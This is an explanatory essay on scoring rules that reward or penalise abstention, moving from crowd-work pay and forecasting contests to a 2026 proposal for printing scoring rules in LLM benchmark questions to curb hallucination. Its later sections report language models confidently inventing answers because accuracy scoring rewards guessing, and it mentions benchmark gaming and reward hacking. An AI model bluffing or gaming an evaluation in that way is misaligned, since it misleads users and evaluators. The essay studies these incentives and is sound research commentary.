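All the rules so far add up the scores from separate questions. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) introduced one that multiplies them, for companies that pay crowd workers to label images or transcribe text online. These workers usually earn money for each question they complete, so they have a reason to guess. The rule is meant to make them skip any question on which their confidence is below a chosen threshold T.

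The employer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases the pay on those alone. The pay starts at a fixed amount. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 50% and there are three hidden questions. The pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer, up to 80 cents.

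A worker with probability p of being right multiplies her expected pay by p/T if she answers and leaves it unchanged if she skips. Answering is therefore better when p is above T, exactly as under an additive rule with the same threshold. The two rules differ in how much they pay people who know nothing. Under an additive rule with the same 80-cent maximum, a right answer would earn 26.7 cents, a skipped question 13.3 cents and a wrong answer nothing. Someone who guesses at random on two-option questions would average 40 cents, as would someone who skips everything. Under Shah and Zhou's rule, both would average 10 cents. That amount shrinks exponentially as the number of hidden questions grows, while under the additive rule it stays at 40 cents.

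Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that both encourages workers to answer above T and skip below it, and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are all wrong, a requirement they call "no free lunch". Although the second condition applies only to workers who get every attempted hidden question wrong, the two conditions together require a rule that takes everything away for one mistake.

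With two hidden questions and a minimum payment of zero, the argument is short. Consider a worker who got the first question wrong. If she is exactly T sure of the second, answering and skipping must give her the same expected pay:

T × (pay for wrong, right) + (1 − T) × (pay for wrong, wrong) = pay for wrong, skipped.

The right-hand side is zero because her only attempted answer was wrong. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must be zero too. The worker therefore gets nothing after one wrong answer, even if her other answer is right. Shah and Zhou extend this reasoning to any number of hidden questions.

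Unlike an additive rule, the multiplicative rule requires a worker's chances of being right on different questions to be independent. Suppose T is 70% and a worker faces two hidden questions that depend on the same fact, so she has a 60% chance of getting both right and a 40% chance of getting both wrong. She should skip them, since she is less than 70% sure of either. But answering both multiplies her expected pay by 0.6/0.7², or about 1.22, so she gains on average by ignoring the threshold.

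The rule also makes pay very uncertain, so a risk-averse worker may skip questions that she should answer. Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and that workers do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so luck soon averages out. Their argument wouldn't apply to an exam that a student takes once.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for such work, in nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a fixed amount per right answer and another 35 got the multiplying payment with the option to skip. The second group made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, usually for the same total pay or less. Skipping left the employer with fewer answers, so Shah and Zhou also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most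 cases, the second group's combined answers still had fewer errors than the first group's, often half as many or fewer.

The workers on the ordinary payment had no option to skip, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule and how much from letting people say they weren't sure. Shah and Zhou called the results preliminary. They didn't expect workers to understand the rule fully after a handful of tasks, and thought moderate changes to the amounts would have made little difference.

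## Forecasting contests and weather warnings

A crowd worker who skips a question tells the employer only that she isn't sure. But when a weather forecaster issues no warning, people will assume that no storm is coming, so not issuing one is a mistake if a storm does come.

### Setting a threshold for warnings

Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model. Suppose a market trader can pay $300 to pack up before a storm, and will lose $1,000 of stock if a storm catches him unprepared. Staying open costs him $1,000 × p on average, where p is the chance of a storm, so he should pack up when p is above 300/1,000, or 30%.

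With hindsight, a false alarm wastes $300. A miss wastes $700, because avoiding the $1,000 loss would have cost $300. The ratio of these two amounts, about 0.43, acts as the penalty L, and t = L/(1 + L) again gives 30%. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) scores forecasts this way for a user with any threshold t. The penalty is 2t points for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss, or 0.6 and 1.4 for the trader. In one of the paper's examples, a city cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. That threshold makes sense if cancelling needlessly is one and a half times as bad as failing to cancel when a storm comes.

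A blank in a quiz always scores 0, but here giving no warning scores 0 only in fine weather and loses 2(1 − t) points in a storm. The threshold stays the same, because the forecaster's choice depends only on the difference in score between warning and not warning. But always abstaining is no longer a safe baseline, because a forecaster who never warns the trader loses 1.4 points with every storm.

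Loveday and colleagues work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which sends daily thunderstorm outlooks to emergency services. Forecasters write "nil" if the chance of a storm is below 9.5%, "possible" if it is between 9.5% and 29.5%, and "likely" if it is higher. Each outlook therefore combines two decisions about whether to warn, one at each threshold. Adding up the costs of both, with equal weight, gives these scores, where lower is better:

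| Outlook | Cost if no storm | Cost if storm | Average cost at 5% chance | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nil | 0 | 3.22 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Possible | 0.19 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Likely | 0.78 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The largest penalty is for writing "nil" before a storm, which counts as a miss at both thresholds. Where storms occur on one day in five, a forecaster who always wrote "nil" would lose an average of 0.64 points a day, compared with 0.43 for one who always wrote "possible".

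Loveday and colleagues used this score to compare the human forecasters' outlooks with outlooks derived from computer forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The forecasters did better than the Bureau's automated system by about 0.05 points per forecast, and about as well as a new research system.

The Bureau also publishes percentages, which its meteorologists adjusted to agree with the outlooks. When the outlook was "possible", they often capped the published chance just below 30%. The cap helped users with thresholds of 30% or more, but users with thresholds between 22% and 29% would have done better with the original automated forecasts.

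Some common measures don't even give the forecaster a fixed threshold. The critical success index, which many studies of thunderstorm forecasts report, divides the number of hits by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. To raise her index, a forecaster should warn whenever

p ≥ CSI/(1 + CSI),

where CSI is her index so far. This is the formula for t with her own record in place of the penalty. With an index of 0.25, she should warn at a 20% chance or higher, and with an index of 0.5 at 33%, although a false alarm costs the public the same in both cases.

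### What Metaculus gives a forecaster who skips a question

Forecasting contests usually ask for a probability, so people can express doubt without staying silent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the simplest score is the baseline score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes-or-no question as

baseline score = 100 × (ln q − ln 0.5)/ln 2,

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way, and complete certainty in the right outcome would score 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

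A forecaster who skips the question also scores 0. She could get the same score by reporting 50%, and because the rule is strictly proper, an honest report has a higher expected score than 50% unless 50% is what she believes. So an honest and calibrated forecaster never has a negative expected score, and abstaining gives her no advantage. If she believes the probability is p, her expected score is

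100 × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

This is 0 at 50%, about 3 at 60%, 28 at 80% and 71 at 95%.

The guarantee no longer holds if she is overconfident. Suppose she reports 90% on questions where she is right 60% of the time. A right forecast earns 85 points and a wrong one loses 232, so she averages −42 points per question and would do better to skip them all.

Metaculus also averages the score over the time a question is open, and counts 0 for any period before the first forecast. In one of its examples, a forecaster misses the first day of a five-day question and scores −32, 49, 49 and 68 on the remaining days, for an average of 27. Someone who expects a positive score therefore gains by starting early.

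The second score, the peer score, compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln q − average of ln q among the other forecasters).

The scores of all the forecasters on a question add up to zero. Skipping again earns 0, but a score of 0 now means matching the average performance of the people who forecast, which may be much harder than matching a coin toss.

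Suppose a forecaster has no idea how a court will rule and would say 50%. She expects the other forecasters to be lawyers who are 80% sure of their forecasts and right 80% of the time. Her expected peer score would be −19, so she should skip the question. The same forecast would have a baseline score of 0.

If she can see the lawyers' forecasts, however, she can do better by copying them than by skipping. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, the median of all forecasts with more weight on recent ones, and this prediction usually earns a positive peer score. To make people think for themselves, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for the first part of many tournament questions. The incentive to skip is strongest during that period, when a forecaster has to guess how much the others know.

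Comparative scores also reward forecasters for making others score worse. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to make poor forecasts on questions she has answered. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, she forecasts 80%, and four others forecast 70%. Her expected peer score is about 3. If she adds four puppet accounts with forecasts of 5%, it rises to about 97, although she has added no information and made the crowd's forecast worse.

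### Choosing questions to improve a ranking

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, shows each user's average Brier score. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site calculates a score for each day on which the user had an active forecast. Questions the user never forecast don't affect the average, and neither do the days before the user's first forecast on a question.

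Under an average like this, skipping a question has the same effect as answering it with one's usual accuracy. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so answering a new question should improve her average only if p(1 − p) is below it. If her average is 0.10, she should skip every question on which she is less than about 89% sure. She can also wait to forecast until the outcome is nearly certain. Either way, she will appear more accurate than an equally skilled colleague who forecasts close elections months ahead.

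The people who run a comparison can cause the same distortion by choosing which events to score. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing how well two systems predict heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours when at least 20 mm fell, the second system's developers should always forecast more than 20 mm, since hours with less rain aren't scored. If it instead scores only the hours when the first system forecast at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can't do better than forecast honestly, but the first system's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

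Questions that can end early cause a similar problem, because the outcome determines how many days count. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing a job immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will lose the job this year is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scoring stopped when the question was settled, this forecast would average 36 baseline points, while claiming 99% this week would average 68. The first week's forecast would determine the whole score if Alex failed the review, but would count for only 1/52 of it otherwise. Metaculus therefore scores the remaining days of the year as zero after a question ends early. The honest forecast then averages 56 points and the exaggerated one 48.

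### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Whatever a contest does about skipped questions, it in effect assigns a score to them.

| Ranking | A skipped question counts as | Who gains by skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | the forecaster's own average | anyone who finds the question harder than her usual ones |
| Total baseline score | a forecast of 50% | only people who misjudge their own accuracy |
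| Total peer score | the average of the other forecasters | anyone who expects to do worse than they will |

Relative scores correct for a question's difficulty. Good Judgment Open also shows each user the median Brier score of all users with an active forecast, averaged over the days when that user had one. If a forecaster chooses only easy questions, or joins only at the end, the median will be good too. But she can still look for questions on which the crowd is weak, and a relative score doesn't show whether she would have done well on the rest.

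Adding up scores gives people a reason to answer more questions. One Metaculus leaderboard ranks forecasters by total baseline score. According to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, this recognises those who predict on many questions. But a diligent forecaster can overtake a more accurate one who has less time. In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up peer scores instead, and contestants get 0 for each question they didn't forecast.

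The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people at forecasting. It draws half of the questions from prediction sites and generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Systems enter at different times, so they face different questions. The institute therefore stopped ranking them by plain Brier score and now adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

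For a question from a prediction site, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the system's score. Suppose one system scores 0.09 on a question where the market scored 0.16, and another scores 0.04 where the market scored 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the second system has the better raw score, but the first has the better adjusted score, at −0.07 compared with 0.03. The other questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together.

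According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an AI system must answer at least 95% of its questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in the rest with forecasts of 50%. Each of these forecasts has a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster can always expect to do at least that well, so it can't expect to gain by skipping questions. Filling in 5% of the answers adds at most 0.0125 to the average Brier score, which is more than half of the 0.02 gap between the best language model and the human experts in October 2025.

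The institute tested the methods on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment isn't perfect on real data. When the market's Brier score on a question is 0.1 worse, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 worse, so a system that could choose its questions would gain by picking those the market was unsure about.

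### The human baseline in 2026

These methods matter most when comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction sites.

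The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on questions that the newer systems never saw. The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and again in *Not So Fast*. It also pointed out that the superforecasters, who normally discuss and revise their forecasts, had worked largely alone with little chance to update them. The institute acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

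The scale of the scores adds to the confusion. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' index on questions from prediction sites fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the way the benchmark converts adjusted scores back to the index. The conversion adds the average difficulty of all the questions, and newer questions had raised that average.

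The index always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but that doesn't make it strictly proper, contrary to what Kučinskas and colleagues say. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who is 70% sure an event will happen would expect 58 points for reporting 70% and 70 points for reporting 100%. The problem fades over hundreds of questions, because the average Brier score then depends little on luck, but the index would be a bad way to reward individual forecasts.

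Metaculus avoids extrapolation by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals individually did better than every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had led by 20 points.

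### Does choosing questions help the crowd?

Contest organisers have reason to make everyone answer every question if they want a fair ranking, but they may want to allow abstention if their aim is the best combined forecast, because people who know nothing about a question add noise to that forecast.

Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Making a Wiser Crowd*, compared the combined judgements of people who chose which questions to answer with those of people who had to answer assigned questions. The crowds that chose their questions were more accurate, because people have some idea of what they know, so when they can choose, each question attracts a better-informed group.

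That advantage depends on people skipping questions for the right reason. A forecaster who skips a question because the lawyers know more improves the crowd's forecast. If she skips it only because an uncertain question would worsen her average Brier score, the crowd may lose useful information, since a well-judged 60% can be the best forecast available. The average Brier score encourages this second kind of skipping, while the peer score encourages the first because it compares her with the other forecasters on the same question.

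### How prizes for first place reward extreme forecasts

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters in a contest with a single prize may be more likely to win if they don't report their true beliefs. Like *Jeopardy!* players near the end of a game, they want to beat everyone else rather than maximise their expected score.

Suppose a hundred contestants forecast five unrelated events, and all of them correctly believe that each event has an 80% chance of happening. If everyone reports 80%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a draw for the prize. If one contestant instead reports 99% on all five, her expected Metaculus baseline score falls from 28 to −34 per question. But there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five events happen, in which case she scores 493 points to everyone else's 339 and wins outright.

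Others may copy her. If ten contestants report 99% on every event, an eleventh who does the same would share the 33% chance of winning with them, which leaves him 3%. He would do better to report 99% on four events and 1% on the fifth, even though he thinks the 1% forecast is absurd. He then wins if the fifth event is the only upset, which has a probability of 8%.

Small contests favour overconfidence even when nobody intends it. Suppose the crowd gives each of a dozen unrelated events a 2% chance, and one forecaster correctly says 5%. There is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the crowd outscores her. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* makes this point about Good Judgment Open, and warns that counting someone's "top ten finishes" would reward overconfidence, because a reckless forecaster's occasional very bad scores don't reduce that count.

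Sharing the prize money more widely weakens the incentive to exaggerate but need not remove it. Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prizes in proportion to

e^(total score) × coverage,

where coverage measured how many of the questions a contestant had forecast and how early. The score for each question was log₂(q/m), with m the median probability that the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. A contestant who agreed with the crowd that an event had an 80% chance could raise her expected winnings by about 9% by reporting 99%, as long as her share of the prize money stayed small. Each further question multiplied the advantage.

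Metaculus now makes each contestant's share of the prize proportional to the square of her total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring encourages people to forecast every question, since doubling the total quadruples the prize. It still partly rewards luck, because the average of the squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance. Suppose a contestant averages 5 points per question with a standard deviation of 40. Over ten independent questions, her average total would be 50, whose square is 2,500, while the variance would be 16,000, so she would have good reason to gamble. Over a thousand, the square would be 25 million and the variance 1.6 million, and accuracy would matter far more than luck. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

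## The 2026 proposal to print the scoring rule in the question

Metaculus contestants can look up the scoring formula before forecasting, and students who took the old SAT knew that a wrong answer would lose them a quarter of a mark. But a language model taking a benchmark is usually given only the question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed adding the scoring rule to the question, so that a model, like a student, can use it to decide whether to guess. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, seven months after a preprint with the same main argument. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI.

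The proposal aims to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots responded with "I don't know" or a request for more context.

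### How accuracy scores favour models that guess

Under plain accuracy, a test-taker who guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one who abstains. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with how this affects language model development, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between training data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose a team finds a technique that makes its model abstain when unsure, which removes many wrong answers and a few lucky right ones. Because accuracy counts only right answers, the more reliable model scores lower, and the team has a reason to drop the technique.

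Researchers have built benchmarks that measure hallucination directly. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that even a good one has little effect against hundreds of accuracy-based tests. They therefore want to change the scoring of the best-known benchmarks instead of adding new ones.

They also don't expect better models to solve the problem. Some questions have answers that no model could find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. A web search can help, but when it finds nothing, an accuracy score still rewards guessing.

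The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to sort statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, this method will sometimes sort statements wrongly, and the error rate of the model's own output must be at least roughly twice the rate of these mistakes. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, but it will rarely miss a country's capital, which the text mentions many times. The result applies to models that closely reproduce the probabilities in their training text. Later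 training can change those probabilities and teach the model to abstain, but accuracy scores discourage abstaining.

### Ten influential evaluations

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, covering ten different evaluations, to find out how common such scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing evaluations, three of which appear on both. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam have their own questions.

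| Evaluation | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | difficult science questions | multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | questions from many subjects | multiple choice |
| IFEval | following instructions about a text | a program checks each instruction |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | match with the known answer |
| WildBench | requests from real users | a language model gives 1 to 10 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | multiple choice or exact match |
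| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | match with the known answer |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | multiple choice |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | the repaired program must pass tests |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | multiple choice or match with the known answer |

Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench is the exception, but abstaining probably still scores worse than bluffing on it. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations.

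Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination. A model that gets every answer wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error, just as it has a perfect Brier score. A model that gets every answer right with 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error, although it never hallucinates.

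The sample is small and covers only headline rankings, but it includes tests that OpenAI and Google cite when they release models. HELM, for example, includes hundreds of other evaluations, and in one of them, a test of social bias, the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. Abstention also makes little sense for some of the ten. An IFEval task may be to write a summary without commas, which a model has no obvious reason to decline.

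The review shows that the main scoreboards don't reward abstention, but it can't show how much hallucination this causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate the two causes experimentally.

### Open and closed rubrics

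Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the scoring of errors and abstentions is clear to the model. With a closed rubric, the grader may still subtract points for errors, but the model answers without this information.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding "Answer only if you are > t confident" to each question, followed by the points for each outcome. For the experiment in the *Nature* paper, they replaced penalties for wrong answers with rewards for abstaining, which they considered easier to understand. Moon (2026) quotes the new wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. For a threshold of 75%, it is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a sentence giving abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer. For a threshold of zero, the instruction is never to abstain.

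The main reason for printing the rule is that developers must otherwise guess which confidence threshold the marker is using. Suppose one model answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, and another with the same knowledge answers only when it is more than 90% sure. The first will score higher with a penalty of 1 and the second with a penalty of 9, so neither is better in general. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every threshold.

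Printing the rule also makes it less important to agree on the right penalty. An ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which depends on the question and who is asking. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call such a penalty impractical and say that arbitrary or even random thresholds would do if the instructions state them. They define behavioural calibration as the ability to answer only when confidence is above the stated threshold. An examiner can test for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

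The proposal is to add these instructions to existing evaluations. On SWE-bench, for instance, a model would submit a repair only if it was confident enough that the repair would pass the tests. At a confidence threshold of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, so a benchmark could keep reporting its usual score and add scores at other thresholds.

### An experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, one of which asks when a man with a very long name, the Mexican politician Santa Anna, was vice president. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*,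 lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

The mitigation technique has a model answer the same question twice. If the two answers agree, the model gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compared the score from this technique with the average score of the same two answers without the check. They tested the bare question and versions with printed thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

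When the printed threshold was zero, they changed the mitigation. Since the instructions forbade abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers.

The table gives the average score per question on the penalty scale, first without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
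| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The mitigation lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. With an open rubric, the mitigation raises every score in the table, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

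Subtracting the closed-rubric score at a penalty of 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which accuracy alone does not show. With the mitigation, this share falls from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. Per hundred questions, Grok 4 gives 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones, which raises its score at any penalty above 13/32, or about 0.4, equivalent to a threshold of 29%. The corresponding thresholds are about 19% for GPT-5 and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro.

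A hidden penalty of 1 is therefore enough for the mitigation to improve all four models' scores. Printing the rule also changes how the models answer. Even without the mitigation, every model scored higher at a penalty of 1 when the question stated the penalty than when it didn't. At a penalty of 0, the instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. With the bare question, Opus was 12 percentage points behind GPT-5, mostly because it abstained more often. When both models were told to guess, the gap was 4 points.

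The gains in open-rubric accuracy are weaker evidence for the proposal because they are only 1 or 2 percentage points and come from choosing the better of two answers, which a developer could also do on a closed-rubric test. Kalai and colleagues reply in effect that a technique can switch between choosing and abstaining only if the rule is stated. That is true, but it means the experiment compares a fixed technique under closed rubrics with an adaptable one under open rubrics. The experiment also used finished models, so it shows which version would win a comparison, not whether developers would adopt it or how training on such scores would affect models.

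### Below the score of an empty sheet

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the mitigation scored below zero, even though the instructions stated the threshold. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to avoiding this with the bare question. It got 71% right and about 28% wrong, which would score 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13 at a penalty of 3. About 72% of its answers were right, just short of the 75% needed to break even. The other three models were right on only 51% to 55% of theirs, so they would have had to be much more selective about which questions they answered.

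With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models were strongly overconfident. A model that judges its confidence well could fail in the same way if it ignored the threshold, and Moon has since tested smaller models to tell the two explanations apart.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The clearest example of how printing the rule can change a ranking is a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with the instruction never to abstain.

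| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no instructions, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The net scores, right minus wrong, are 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 points per hundred questions for GPT-5-mini and 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2 for o4-mini. Abstaining on every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

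Even a small penalty reverses the order. The two models tie when 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, which gives L = 4.6/56, or about 0.08. This corresponds to a confidence threshold below 8%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer even if it had a more than 90% chance of being wrong.

Telling the models never to abstain reverses their accuracy ranking, even with no penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5-mini rises to 21.8%, while o4-mini, which was already guessing at almost everything, stays at about 20%. The 1.6-point difference is statistically significant. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, but its accuracy had been lower because it abstained.

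It also chose well when to abstain. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. Its guesses on those questions were therefore right roughly 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave when it could abstain. This is an estimate, because the instruction may also have changed some of its other answers.

### When nobody states a threshold

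People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow printed thresholds perfectly and still bluff when a question has none. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and say that closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling real use.

Some users could benefit directly, because the preprint allows the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. A company that offers medical information could set a high threshold, and a trivia app could set a low one. But for a general-purpose chatbot, someone still has to decide what the model should do when it has no instructions. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any threshold above zero.

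The right threshold also varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating the capacity of a lift, and that overestimating that capacity is worse than a small error that leads a student astray. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Horokh and Rizzo (2026) wrote up in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai observed that the stakes of the same question can also vary. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could cause harm in a hospital that uses birthdays to check which treatment a patient needs.

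Kalai and colleagues consider a fixed net score better than accuracy, but their main objection is that it always sets the confidence threshold at 50%, whatever the situation. With open rubrics, they instead specify a threshold in each question. A good open-rubric score therefore shows that a model can apply a given threshold, but not that it can choose a sensible one. They suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model can choose well, although they expect different kinds of harm to be difficult to compare.

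Kalai and colleagues also accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple. A respondent can also give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a date, leave out a doubtful detail, or ask what the question meant. In a long biography, one wrong date is less serious than ten invented jobs, but the basic scheme would mark either version as an error. In the preprint, they call the scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as an improvement on right-or-wrong marking, which has no place for uncertainty.

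### Would people use a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield responded to the preprint in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argued that people used to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. In an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, Xing had seen displays that flagged uncertain measurements attract less interest than displays with confident readings, even when those readings later proved inaccurate.

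A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News reacted similarly, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025). In the figures OpenAI released with the preprint, its newer small model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, and the commenter wrote that "Nobody would use something that did that".

The concern about users is reasonable, but neither percentage is strong evidence about everyday use. SimpleQA contains many obscure questions that few people would ask. Xing describes 30% as a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis of uncertainty in training data, but the closest figure there is 20%. That figure comes from the hypothetical example about birthdays and applies to models that have had only pretraining.

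On the questions that GPT-5-mini declined in the later experiment, guessing would have given users about nine wrong answers for every right one. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* quotes Velldal, who partly disagrees with Xing. He says people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong", though he adds that an overcautious model wouldn't be very useful either.

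Open rubrics don't require a chatbot to be cautious. Kalai and colleagues want models that guess when the instructions call for it and abstain when they don't, so a company whose customers prefer guesses could still offer a chatbot that guesses. Xing's argument is stronger as a prediction about companies. If confident answers attract more users, a change in benchmark scoring may not persuade developers to release models that abstain.

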